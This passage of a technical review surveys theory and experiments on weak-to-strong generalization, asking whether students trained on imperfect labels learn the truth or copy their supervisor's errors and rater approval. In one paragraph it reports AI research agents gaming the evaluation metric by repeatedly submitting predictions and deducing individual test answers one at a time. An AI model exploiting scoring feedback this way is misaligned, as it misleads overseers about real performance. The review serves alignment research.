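Principal component analysis (PCA) represents pretraining. It finds the direction along which unlabeled data vary most, which becomes the student's starting direction, up to a sign. The weak labels first determine the sign, which is one bit of information, and the student then trains on them by gradient descent.

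The starting point matters because $f$ is deliberately hard to learn from scratch. In a million dimensions, a random direction has a correlation of around 0.001 with the truth, and in this setting a student that starts there makes no progress even with correct labels. A student that starts close enough to the truth is in a different position. Inside a region around $v_*$, its direction $w$ satisfies

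$$\langle \nabla L_{\text{weak}}(w),\, w - v_*\rangle \;\ge\; \mu\,\|w - v_*\|^2 - \varphi\,\|w - v_*\|.$$

Here $L_{\text{weak}}$ is the error on the supervisor's labels. When the left side is positive, a small step that reduces this error also brings the student closer to the truth. The constant $\mu$ measures how sharply the true error curves around $v_*$, and $\varphi$ is the most that the supervisor's mistakes can change the gradient. The right side is positive when the student is more than $\varphi/\mu$ from the truth, so even faulty labels move it in the right direction from there. The supervisor's bias can cancel this effect once the student is closer.

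Yao and colleagues then bound the student's expected squared distance from the truth. The bound starts at the edge of the region and falls toward a limit,

$$\frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\varphi^2}{\mu^2},$$

where the first term comes from the randomness of individual training steps and the second from the supervisor's bias. The region they can guarantee is small, with a radius between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees for the three functions they worked out, although in simulations it extended to about 50 degrees.

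The bound guarantees the student an advantage only over a supervisor outside the region. The supervisor's own direction fits its labels perfectly, so the gradient there is zero. The inequality then implies that a supervisor inside the region is at most $\varphi/\mu$ from the truth. The student's limit is at least twice the square of that distance, so the bound never shows the student doing better than such a supervisor. The simulations are consistent with this. Students with a good starting point quickly beat the supervisor but drifted back toward its level when training continued long enough, which the bound permits but does not predict.

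The supervisor's error can be prominent in this model, because the spike only has to be correlated with the truth. The spike could even be $v_{\text{weak}}$ itself if the supervisor is accurate enough. The student would then start close to the supervisor's solution, and training on the supervisor's labels would not move it away. Because the model has only one spike, it cannot represent truth and approval as two separate prominent concepts or show how their relative prominence changes during pretraining, although Yao and colleagues did track weak-to-strong performance across the pretraining checkpoints of real language models.

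A similar rise and fall can occur without pretraining. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) study a two-layer network that starts from random weights. Its inputs contain easy signals, hard signals or both, much as a picture of a dog may show its face, its tail or both. The supervisor can use only the easy signals, so it does no better than guessing on inputs with only hard ones. But it correctly labels inputs that contain both, and the student can learn the hard signals from these. Oh, Song and Yun prove that, with plenty of data, the student at some early point in training predicts the true label of every training example, including those the supervisor got wrong.

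In their simulation with 20,000 examples, a supervisor with 85.1 percent accuracy produced a nearly perfect student, which then got worse with further training. They attribute the decline to the mislabeled examples, which dominate the gradient once the student has fitted the correctly labeled ones. The supervisor's errors in this model are unrelated to either kind of signal, so they are not a prominent concept, yet the student eventually falls back to roughly the supervisor's accuracy. This student also had no prior knowledge, which makes a weak-to-strong gain weaker evidence that a student already had the relevant knowledge.

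### Errors that the student memorizes harmlessly

Stopping training early is not always necessary. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) describes a student that reproduces every one of its supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, and still classifies new cases almost perfectly. Benign overfitting means fitting faulty training data exactly without harming later predictions.

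The student in their model has far more features than training examples. A few favored directions vary much more than the rest, and the truth is one of them. Many sets of weights would reproduce the labels, and training finds the one with the smallest total size. This solution uses the favored directions where it can, because a small weight on a large feature has a large effect. Each weak label carries a little information about the truth, all of it along the same favored direction, so it adds up across examples. The student fits the rest of each label with tiny adjustments along a vast number of ordinary directions. These adjustments effectively memorize individual examples, and they mostly cancel out on new ones.

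Wu and Sahai measure the two effects as survival, the amount of true signal left in the student, and contamination, the amount of everything else. The student's accuracy is

$$\frac12 + \frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac{\text{survival}}{\text{contamination}}\right),$$

so a ratio of 1 gives 75 percent and a ratio of 10 about 97 percent. As the problem grows, the ratio goes either to zero or to infinity, depending on the number of weak labels. Suppose the supervisor learned from $n$ correct labels and has $n^2$ features, while the student has $n^3$. Each has $\sqrt n$ favored directions, and each of these has $n^{0.3}$ times the variance of an ordinary direction in the supervisor but $n^{1.5}$ times in the student. With fewer than about $n^{1.2}$ weak labels, the student ends up guessing. With more than that (up to $n^{1.5}$, where this part of the theory stops), it approaches perfection. The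 supervisor's own accuracy approaches 50 percent in either case.

The gain in the theorem depends on the difference between how strongly the student and the supervisor favor the truth, and it disappears if they favor it equally. Throughout the range the theorem covers, PCA on the unlabeled examples could not have found the favored directions. A concept can therefore be prominent enough for weak labels to pick out but too faint for PCA to find without labels.

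Wu and Sahai's assumptions keep the supervisor's errors out of the prominent directions. Directions that are not prominent in the supervisor are not prominent in the student either, and the supervisor's mistakes come mainly from these directions. They discuss what would happen without this restriction but do not prove it. If the direction behind the mistakes were moderately prominent in the student, they expect the student would imitate the supervisor once it had enough labels. The less prominent that direction, the wider the range in which the student would still do better than the supervisor. They also expect imitation when the student is trained by gradient descent on many more labels than it has features, because it can then no longer memorize the mistakes one by one.

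Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, state more generally which errors a student inherits. They leave the pretrained representations fixed and train only a linear layer on top. Their central quantity is the mean squared difference between the predictions of two versions of the strong model, one trained on weak labels and one on correct labels. It is approximately

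$$\left\| P_s\,(I - P_w)\,\frac{y}{\sqrt n} \right\|^2,$$

where $y$ lists the correct labels for $n$ examples. The matrix $P_w$ keeps the patterns that the supervisor can express through its principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most reliably, so $(I - P_w)y$ is what the supervisor failed to learn. The matrix $P_s$ then keeps whatever part of this failure the strong model can express through its own principal components. Both matrices shrink each component by the factor $\kappa/(\kappa+\beta)$, where $\kappa$ is the component's variance and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty on large weights. With $\beta = 1$, a component with variance 9 keeps 90 percent of its size, and one with variance 1/9 keeps 10 percent.

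In the simplest example, the correct answer $y$ is a random number with variance 1. The supervisor's main feature mixes $y$ with an unrelated number $\zeta$, with 60 percent of the variance coming from $y$. The supervisor's best prediction from this feature is about $0.6y + 0.49\zeta$, which has a mean squared error of 0.40. Of this, 0.16 comes from predicting $0.6y$ instead of $y$, and 0.24 comes from the $\zeta$ term. The strong model has a clean feature for $y$ and none for $\zeta$, so it inherits only the first error. Its mean squared error is 0.16, even though it fits the supervisor's outputs on the training examples almost perfectly.

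If the strong model in the example has a second principal feature equal to $\zeta$, it can express everything the supervisor gets wrong. With a light penalty on large weights, it copies all of the supervisor's error, and its own error goes back up to 0.40 even though it still has a clean feature for $y$. The formula therefore allows for prominent errors and implies that the strong model inherits them.

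A bound on the same quantity can be computed without labels, because it depends only on how $P_s$ and $P_w$ overlap. Xue and colleagues found that this bound tracked weak-to-strong performance in tests with 52 language models. But because it uses no labels, it does not show whether a direction that the strong model can express and the supervisor cannot is relevant to the task.

In this example the student's error (0.16) is the square of the supervisor's (0.40). *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) finds quadratic improvement in networks with random features. In two of the paper's cases, the student improves on its teacher if and only if the part of the target that the student leaves unlearned is negligible compared with the teacher's error. Random features are not learned from text, so here too a gain does not by itself show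 that pretraining supplied the concept.

### Labels that select a concept

A different group of models comes closer to the idea that labels merely point to something the student already has. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, treat a pretrained model as a mixture of concepts. Concept $k$ has a direction $\beta_k$ and a prior weight $\alpha_k$, which is how readily the model applies it without being asked, and this weight plays the part of salience. Their running example is teaching a model to talk like a pirate. The weak model gets the style right but many facts wrong. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it named John Wayne in fluent pirate. (It was Paul Newman.)

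They argue that ordinary fine-tuning handles this badly. In their analysis, fine-tuning fits the weak labels while a pull of strength $\eta$ holds the model near its original behavior. With plenty of labels, the result is a weighted average of two rules, the supervisor's and the pretrained model's default. Its expected error is at least

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+\eta}\right)^{2}\varepsilon_{\text{weak}}^2 + \left(\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\right)^{2}\varepsilon_{\text{default}}^2 + \frac{\eta\,(1-\alpha_*)(1-\beta_*\!\cdot\beta_{\text{weak}})}{(1+\eta)^2},$$

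where $\varepsilon_{\text{weak}}^2$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{default}}^2$ are the squared biases of the two rules and the star marks the intended concept. A weak pull copies the supervisor's errors and a strong one leaves the model as it was. An intermediate pull can beat the supervisor, but no number of labels brings the error to zero. This conflicts less with the successes proved by Wu and Sahai than it first appears to, because the two models differ in what fine-tuning can do. Here it can only blend two fixed rules, and it has no way to give the intended concept more weight than the other concepts in the default mixture.

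Their remedy is to put some weakly labeled examples in the strong model's prompt, have it answer the training questions afresh, and fine-tune on those answers. Shown a few pirate answers, GPT-3.5 kept the style and named Paul Newman. If the model infers the concept from its prompt as a Bayesian would, the error due to each wrong concept $k$ shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_*}\,e^{-n\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{(\beta_*\!\cdot\beta_{\text{weak}})^2}{36\sigma^2},$$

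where $n$ is the number of examples in the prompt and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the answers. (This $\rho$ is unrelated to the alignment coefficient above.) Prominence buys a head start measured in examples. A wrong concept with 100 times the prior weight of the intended one costs about $4.6/\rho$ extra examples, since the natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6.

The theorem assumes that the supervisor's direction is orthogonal to every concept except the intended one. Under this assumption of Somerstep and colleagues, the supervisor's errors can make the labels less informative but can never point to a rival concept, which would be the hardest case. The assumption is reasonable in the pirate example, because getting the cast of a film wrong has little to do with style. It is much less reasonable for a rater whose mistakes follow a concept that the model has already learned.

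Suppose the supervisor's direction were instead a blend, $a\beta_{\text{truth}} + b\beta_{\text{rater}}$. A Bayesian reasoner converges on the concept closest to the labels it has seen, so with enough examples the model would converge on truth if $a$ is greater than $b$ and on the rater's view if $b$ is greater. Converging on truth is better than copying the blend because it removes the rater's share of the error entirely. But in the worked example the labels equal $r$ exactly, so a high prior weight on truth would only delay convergence on the rater's view.

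In Awano and Suzuki's model, the student learns the intended direction during fine-tuning, within a small subspace identified by pretraining, instead of choosing from a given list. The true reward is a sum of terms, one per task, each depending on a single direction. The supervisor is a small network whose neurons nearly align with one task's direction, and the student is a larger network with a group of neurons for each task. When the student trains on the supervisor's outputs, the number of steps it needs grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$, where $s$ is the dimension of the subspace, and does not depend on the dimension $d$ of the whole space.

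In Awano and Suzuki's simulation, $d$ was 1,024 and $s$ was 128. Within 10,000 steps, the target-task neurons that started out reasonably well placed reached an alignment of about 0.95 with the right direction, and the neurons for a second, related task kept their alignment. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same network directly on correct labels. After 20 million steps, that network had not finished learning the target, and its neurons for the second task had shifted to an alignment of about 0.8 with the target direction.

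The two procedures differ in their inputs as well as their labels, so the result does not show that weak labels are better than correct ones. In weak-to-strong training, the strong model generates nearly all its inputs from the relevant subspace, whereas the comparison uses inputs from the whole space. Weak-to-strong training also passes the supervisor's outputs through a nonlinear function that makes the signal easier to detect, although Awano and Suzuki show that this function alone would not close the gap when the subspace is small enough.

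The student's guaranteed accuracy in the theorem is also limited by the supervisor's error, which must itself be small, at most of the order of $1/\sqrt s$ (about 0.09 in the simulation). The student is superior because it learns the target and keeps other abilities that the supervisor never had, not because it outdoes the supervisor at the supervisor's own task. The theorem therefore explains how labels can bring out a concept that pretraining had only roughly located, but not a result like the one on SciQ, where the student's labels were wrong a third of the time.

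The proof assumes that the supervisor nearly matches the intended direction, which rules out a prominent error. But it doesn't rely on this direction being the true one. If the supervisor followed approval instead, and approval lay in the same subspace, the proof would apply unchanged with approval as the target, and the student would learn it just as fast. The subspace narrows down the candidate directions, and the labels alone determine which of these the student learns.

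### Errors that teacher and student share

In all these models, the student improves by departing from its labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) make this exact by relating the expected difference in error between teacher and student to how much the two disagree. They also conclude that the student is more likely to outperform the teacher when it approximates the teacher's posterior mean, which is roughly the average of the teachers that the same kind of training could have produced. Averaging removes variance, the part of the error that differs between these teachers, but leaves any bias they all share.

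A student can improve greatly on its teacher by reducing variance. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that when variance dominates the teacher's error, there is always a student whose error falls faster as data grow. Under some conditions, the student's error falls at the best possible rate even though the teacher's variance does not fall. The student can also have less bias if its features suit the task better. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves that a student can outperform its teacher when its penalty on large weights is better matched to the target. The ridge version of the worked example is a case of this, because a feature with a large scale needs only a small weight and so incurs little penalty.

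These gains shrink where the two models rely on the same features. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) divides the student's features into those it shares with the teacher and those it does not. On the shared features, the student reproduces the teacher's variance, and more labels from the same teacher do not reduce it. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) makes a similar division by prominence. The student copies the teacher's precision, good or bad, on concepts prominent enough for it to learn, and filters out the teacher's noise only on less prominent ones.

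Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study a familiar kind of competing concept. Cows usually appear in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model can lean on the background instead of the animal. In their theory both models represent the animal equally well but may represent the background differently. With unlimited labels from the teacher, the two errors are proportional to

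$$\text{teacher: } p_T + \frac{\|(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)\,\mu_T\|^2}{\sigma_\xi^2}, \qquad \text{student: } 1+\|\Xi\|_F^2 + \frac{\|(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)\,\mu_T + (\eta_t-\eta_u)\,\Xi\mu_S\|^2}{\sigma_\xi^2}.$$

The $\eta$'s are the shares of atypical cases, such as cows in deserts, in the teacher's training data ($\eta_\ell$), in the data it labels for the student ($\eta_u$) and in the test data ($\eta_t$). The vectors $\mu_T$ and $\mu_S$ describe how strongly each model's background features separate typical from atypical cases, $\sigma_\xi^2$ is the noise in those features, and $p_T$ is the number of the teacher's background features plus one. The matrix $\Xi$ measures how similar the two models' background features are.

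If the two models represent the background identically, the student's expression reduces to the teacher's, and the gain is zero regardless of the share of untypical cases in each dataset. If their background features have nothing in common, $\Xi$ is zero and the student usually does better, but it can still do worse. Suppose that untypical cases make up 40 percent of the teacher's training data and 10 percent of the data it labels, and that the test data is balanced. The teacher's second term then has a factor of 0.01 and the student's has a factor of 0.09. If the background separates the two groups sharply enough, the student does worse than its teacher no matter how many labels it receives. Liu and colleagues also found, on four image datasets, that the gain generally shrank as the gap between the two shares widened.

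Of the models discussed here, theirs deals most directly with a misleading feature that both parties may represent. But their teacher errs only because it learned from a limited number of noisy labels. Each teacher trained this way would misuse the background differently, and with enough data none would misuse it. More data would not remove the errors of the rater in the worked example, since a thousand raters who all err on the same 10 percent of cases are no more accurate together than one.

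## Experiments with weak, easy or few labels

The theorems in the previous section describe students far simpler than a language model. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published the first large set of experiments on language models. They used a series of pretrained models with the same general design and training data as GPT-4, which was OpenAI's strongest model at the time. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. They tested many pairs of supervisor and student sizes in three settings.

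| Setting | What the student predicts | PGR | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Whether an answer or judgment is right | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises |
| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the two models are close in size | PGR falls |
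| Reward modeling | Which of two chatbot replies a person preferred | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | PGR stays low |

The student beat its supervisor in nearly every pairing, but larger students recovered more of the performance gap only on the language tasks. The salience explanation fits the trend on language tasks well, since a larger model should have a clearer concept of a correct answer.

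The salience explanation fits the chess results less well. The models had seen chess games in pretraining, all by players rated 1800 or higher, and the larger ones could often solve a puzzle without any fine-tuning. Yet some large students trained by very weak supervisors ended up worse at puzzles than they had been before fine-tuning. Good moves were already salient to these models, as measured by prompting, and the weak labels made them less so. Passing the labels up through two intermediate model sizes raised the PGR, which suggests that label quality mattered as well as what the largest model could already do. The same method helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all in reward modeling.

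In reward modeling, the right answer is by definition the reply that a human rater preferred, so rater approval is the intended concept here, not the competing one. The low PGR means that weak labels elicited it poorly. In a later version of their paper, Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may not represent this comparison between replies naturally or saliently. That would be mildly good news for anyone worried that models will learn approval instead of truth. But a preference between two long replies can depend on accuracy, tone and length together, and a model could have a salient concept of what people approve of without having one that matches this mixture.

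### How much the students copied

In reward modeling, students much larger than their supervisors often improved at first and then got worse within the first pass through the data. They were more likely learning a pattern in the supervisor's mistakes than memorizing individual labels, because they had not seen any label twice. The student in the two-feature model of truth and approval also learns such a pattern.

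The language tasks showed the same rise and fall. Stopping each run at its best point gave a median PGR 0.15 higher than letting it finish, but a developer needs correct labels to find that point. Burns and colleagues also tried stopping when the student best matched a held-out set of weak labels, which gave a PGR 0.10 lower than stopping at the best point.

A perfect student would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right. The real students agreed more often than that, so they had copied some of the mistakes. Larger students copied fewer, which surprised the researchers because a larger network has more capacity to fit any pattern. On a yes-or-no task, however, a student that rejects a wrong answer has to give the right one, so copying fewer mistakes is the same as being more accurate on the items the supervisor got wrong. Larger students also agreed less with their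 supervisors on chess, but they recovered a smaller share of the gap there, so the moves they chose instead of the supervisor's were not always better.

Larger students may copy less because they represent the truth more prominently, or because they represent the mistakes of small models less prominently. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may struggle to fit one another's errors, at least with limited data. Like Qwen-14B in the SciQ example, none of their students had any special reason to have learned to predict its supervisor, which corresponds to a scale close to zero for the rater's verdict in the two-feature model. These results therefore cannot show that a student would learn to report the truth rather than its supervisor's opinions if it could already predict those opinions well. In side experiments where the errors were easy to copy, most of the gain disappeared.

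The researchers also tried to reduce copying directly, by rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers. Plain fine-tuning moves the student toward the weak label. The confidence loss moves it instead toward a mixture,

$$\text{target} = (1-\alpha)\,f_{\text{weak}}(x) + \alpha\,\hat f(x),$$

where $f_{\text{weak}}(x)$ is the probability that the supervisor gives to "yes" and $\hat f(x)$ is the student's own current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor thinks an answer is 30 percent likely to be correct, the student thinks it is 80 percent likely, and $\alpha$ is 0.75, the value for the largest students. The target is then 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so training now supports the student's opinion instead of overruling it.

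With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this change raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For small students it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

The added term contains no information about which answers are true, and it would reinforce a wrong prediction as strongly as a right one. The gain therefore implies that the largest students already favored the correct answer on most of the items where they disagreed with their supervisors. This is some of the best evidence in the paper for the salience explanation. Other parts of the setup also helped. The researchers had balanced the tasks so that about half of the answers were correct, and they set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes". They also raised $\alpha$ gradually over the first fifth of training, so the weak labels had already had some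 influence by the time the student's own predictions carried much weight.

### Three tests of salience

Burns and colleagues also looked at salience more directly. On seven of the language tasks, they compared fine-tuning on correct labels with prompting the model, using either no examples or five. Prompting did badly at most model sizes, but for the largest models, prompting with five examples came close to fine-tuning on many of the tasks. Five yes-or-no labels carry at most five bits of information, far too little to teach a model science or ethics, so the largest models must already have had most of what they needed.

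The prompt in this test also described the task, so the labels were not the students' only information about the intended concept. Accuracy fell when the five labels came from a weak model, so the students were still sensitive to a few mistakes. But the largest students did about as well with five weak labels in the prompt as with plain fine-tuning on weak labels, and sometimes better.

Burns and colleagues also tried to make a concept more salient without using labels, drawing on an earlier finding that a network trained to predict online reviews develops a prominent representation of sentiment. Before the weak-to-strong step in reward modeling, they trained the students to predict the text of the chatbot conversations, ignoring the human ratings and including the replies that raters had ranked worst. PGR rose by 0.1 to 0.2, even though they gave the ceiling model the same extra training.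 When they also stopped training at the ideal moment, PGR reached 0.3 to 0.4.

This is the paper's closest approach to an experiment on salience, because it changes the student's pretraining but not the kind of supervision. But the researchers reported no measurement showing that the concept of a preferred reply had become more salient. The extra training also improved models fine-tuned on correct labels, so it may have taught them something about good replies as well as making an existing concept easier to find. Some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, which could have given the students further help.

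The remaining test used linear probes, and its results count against a strictly linear version of the explanation. This version holds that the pretrained model already has a direction that separates right answers from wrong ones, and that fine-tuning only connects the output to it. If so, a probe trained on correct labels should find the same direction and score about as well as a fine-tuned model. In the results given earlier, such probes scored 10 points below fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on weak labels before fitting the probe closed 6 of those points. Connecting the output to an existing direction would not make the correct answers easier to separate, so fine-tuning must have reorganized the model's activations in a useful way, even though many of the labels were wrong.

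A weaker version of the hypothesis is still possible, in which the pretrained model represents correctness in a form that a linear probe can only partly read, and fine-tuning makes that representation more linear. Burns and colleagues also probed only the final activations, just before the model produces its output, so an earlier layer might contain a cleaner linear direction. When they trained probes on weak labels instead of fine-tuning the whole model, students also beat their supervisors, but accuracy was lower overall. The linear part of the concept was therefore enough to produce the effect, but not enough to match fine-tuning.

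### A test without human text

Many of the language tasks resemble online discussions. Web pretraining data may include simple science questions with their answers, which would make a model's knowledge of SciQ unusually easy to elicit. Burns and colleagues call this pretraining leakage. Leakage would make salience look like a general property of pretrained models when it was partly a result of exposure to the task during pretraining.

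The researchers tested this on images, using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as the supervisor. AlexNet classified 56.6 percent of the test photographs correctly. The students were two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from unlabeled images, so neither had been trained on category labels. The researchers left these networks unchanged and fitted linear probes to them using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs. The probe on the weaker network scored 60.7 percent, compared with 63.7 percent when fitted with correct labels, a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.58. The probe on the stronger network scored 64.2 percent with AlexNet's labels and 74.9 percent with correct labels, a PGR of 0.42.

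These students had already learned to group images by category without category labels, and faulty labels were enough to match the groups to their names. This test also supports linearity more than the language results do, because the probes could use only linearly readable information. However, the ceilings also came from linear probes, so the PGR does not include any gains that fine-tuning the whole network might have added.

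### Repeating the experiment on other models

EleutherAI repeated the language experiments with open models, using Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B. On four of the 25 datasets, the supervisor, student and ceiling were all almost perfect, which left no gap to recover. PGR was positive on all 21 others. The confidence loss, which had helped GPT-4 a lot, did better than plain training on 16 of those 21, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). The group notes that the original experiments also showed little benefit from it for models of about this size.

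EleutherAI then tested whether relying more heavily on whatever was salient in the student's activations would improve results. It used the weak labels to fit two kinds of probe to the middle layer of Llama 3. One was a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. The other gave each item the typical label of its 50 nearest neighbors in activation space. In both, a single setting controls how closely the probe follows individual labels rather than the main structure of the activations.

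If correctness were the most prominent relevant feature of that structure, following the structure more closely should help, but in most cases it did not. The probes did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on many datasets and extremely badly on a few, though they occasionally beat it. Increasing the number of neighbors beyond 50 steadily lowered accuracy on most datasets. When the linear probe worked, it did best with a moderate penalty. EleutherAI also used the probes to discard the 10 percent of weak labels that differed most from the probes' predictions, and to generate new labels for the student. Neither method was an improvement.

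These results are a problem for theories that define salience as variance. One such theory is the ridge version of the two-feature model, in which a strong enough penalty makes the model rely on the truth feature. In a real model, the directions with the most variance may reflect a passage's topic or style more than whether an answer is correct. The successful fine-tuning runs suggest that the useful kind of salience depends on how easily gradient descent can change the whole network, which a probe on frozen activations does not measure.

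In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* with a newer student, Qwen3-4B, and a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor. The tasks were to judge which chatbot reply people preferred, whether a mathematical solution was correct, and whether a program was correct. They designed the datasets so that a model could not solve them with memorized text or simple patterns, for example by making right and wrong programs equally common at each level of difficulty. Most standard methods reached a PGR of only about 0.2. On chatbot preferences, two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods and got no higher than 0.23. These low scores on more carefully built tests suggest that some of the earlier success on language tasks may have come from leakage or easy patterns, although the models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

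The researchers then gave the problem to nine AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In five days the agents raised the PGR on chatbot preferences to 0.97. One of their methods, which reached 0.93, comes close to putting the salience explanation into practice. It starts with contrast-consistent search, which finds a truth-like direction without labels. It then uses the weak labels to decide which end of the direction means "better", which takes one bit of information. Finally, it trains the student mostly on examples where the direction and the weak label agree.

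Unlike real developers, the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the resulting PGR. This gave their methods indirect feedback from the correct labels, and some agents worked out the answers to individual test items by changing one prediction at a time. To check for this, the researchers applied two of the methods to mathematics and programming without redesigning them. The best one worked on both. The other, which relied on the student's judgments before training, worked on mathematics but failed on programming, where those judgments were much less accurate.

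Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using data on which replies people found helpful. Accuracy rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They attribute this to the pretrained model's own preferences between replies being too weak to correct the labels. They suspect they asked for those preferences in the wrong way, since they tried only a forced choice between A and B. Both failures occurred where the student's own opinion was weak, as measured by prompting. The salience explanation would predict this, though nobody had made that prediction in advance.

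### Learning from eight examples

Very small training sets test whether the labels need to teach the task at all. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, studied this with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes out a solution and receives a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. They cite earlier work in which a single training example produced a sizable improvement, and in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes helped as much as correct ones. If random rewards work, the improvement must come almost entirely from the model, since such rewards carry no information about the task.

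Rahman and colleagues found that how much a model gains from training on a few problems depends heavily on the model. They trained Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters on eight math problems until its reward leveled off. Its accuracy on the test set MATH-500 rose by 32.1 percentage points, and a run with 2,048 problems did no better on math tests at the same point in training. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters reached its maximum reward three times as quickly, but it had mostly memorized the eight answers, and its accuracy rose by only 10.8 points.

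Wrong answers in the training data also affected the models differently. They did fairly little harm to Qwen in math and science, which its pretraining covered. Llama's test scores in math fell once half or more of the training problems were labeled with wrong answers, and so did Qwen's on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data. Llama's training reward was about the same however many of the answers were wrong, which suggests that Llama learned wrong answers as readily as right ones.

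For each model, the researchers kept only training problems that it had solved between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts. Every model could therefore already solve its training problems some of the time, yet some models generalized and others memorized. Having the ability was not enough for a model to generalize, much as the presence of a grammatical feature was not enough in the experiments by Warstadt and colleagues.

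The starting points may explain part of the difference, because the Llama models had already had instruction training and may have had fewer easy gains left. To test the role of pretraining, Rahman and colleagues further trained the pretrained version of Llama on mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on worked solutions that spelled out the reasoning. After this, the model generalized from eight examples, from partly wrong answers, and from rewards based only on its own outputs.

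The worked reasoning was essential. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not help, and the extra mathematical text strengthened the effect but could not replace the reasoning. The best predictor of success was whether a model's written steps supported its answers before reinforcement learning began. Rahman and colleagues measured this independently of the outcome, which avoids the circularity described earlier. But it measures a model's behavior rather than its representations, so it supports a broader idea of readiness than the salience of a single concept. Yao and colleagues report a related dependence on pretraining. In Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models, students began to outperform their weak supervisors only after enough pretraining.

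### Training on easy questions

Labels can also be correct but too easy. The most optimistic results come from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They trained or prompted Llama 2, with up to 70 billion parameters, on easy questions and tested it on hard ones. Their measure resembles the PGR, but it starts from the untrained model instead of a weak supervisor:

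$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{hard} - \text{untrained}}.$$

All three terms are scores on the hard questions, and "easy" and "hard" refer to the training data. With eight or ten easy examples in the prompt, the model recovered 70 to 100 percent of the gap on school science, college science, trivia and arithmetic word problems. On the two sets of science questions, easy and hard examples worked equally well. In one case, the model solved an eight-step arithmetic problem after seeing only examples with two or three steps.

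Hase and colleagues suggest that the examples lead the model to answer from an internal representation of truthfulness, which should be the same for easy and hard questions. To test the simpler explanation that the examples only show the model what format to answer in, they also used trivially simple examples in the right format. Accuracy depended on the difficulty of the examples as well as their format. Linear probes fitted to 160 easy examples also worked on hard questions. This result supports linearity more than EleutherAI's does, perhaps because these probes were trained on correct labels.

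The effect weakened as the difference in difficulty between training and test questions grew. On college science questions, training on eighth-grade questions recovered 74 percent of the performance gap, and training on third-grade questions recovered 57 percent. The researchers also could not rule out that the models had seen the test questions in pretraining, in which case the models may have been recalling answers to the hard questions rather than generalizing from easier ones.

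Results in chess were less encouraging. Burns and colleagues trained models on puzzles that people find easy and tested them on puzzles rated 2000 or higher. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than the ones they trained on, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On the hardest puzzles they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well, but including harder examples generally raised accuracy further.

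A more recent study challenges the optimistic results directly. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, argue that researchers had been measuring difficulty in the wrong way. They collected the answers that thousands of language models had given to six sets of questions and fitted the model

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}},$$

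where $\theta$ is the ability of a language model and $\beta$ is the difficulty of a question. The resulting difficulties had little to do with school grade, question length or most other human measures. A set of questions that looks hard to people can therefore contain many that are easy for a model, which would make easy-to-hard generalization look better than it is.

They divided each set into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Fine-tuning helped most at nearby levels and less as the gap in difficulty grew. At large gaps, the models sometimes did worse than without fine-tuning. Models trained on the easiest level of MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, did well on the next few levels but poorly on the hardest five.

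The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Kordi and colleagues used models that had already been through instruction training, which had presumably brought out the concept of a correct answer. Such models have little to gain from being shown the concept again, which may be why training at any level barely improved scores on the school science questions. The drops below the untrained score are harder to explain this way. Fine-tuning on easy questions can evidently damage a model's performance on hard ones even when every label is correct.

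It also matters whether the model has to recognize a right answer or produce one. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that models trained to write solutions to math problems struggled to generalize from easy problems to hard ones and vice versa. According to Kordi and colleagues, the same work found that reward models, which only judge solutions, can generalize from easy problems to hard ones. One would expect this if easy labels can single out the concept of a correct solution but cannot teach the skill needed to find one.

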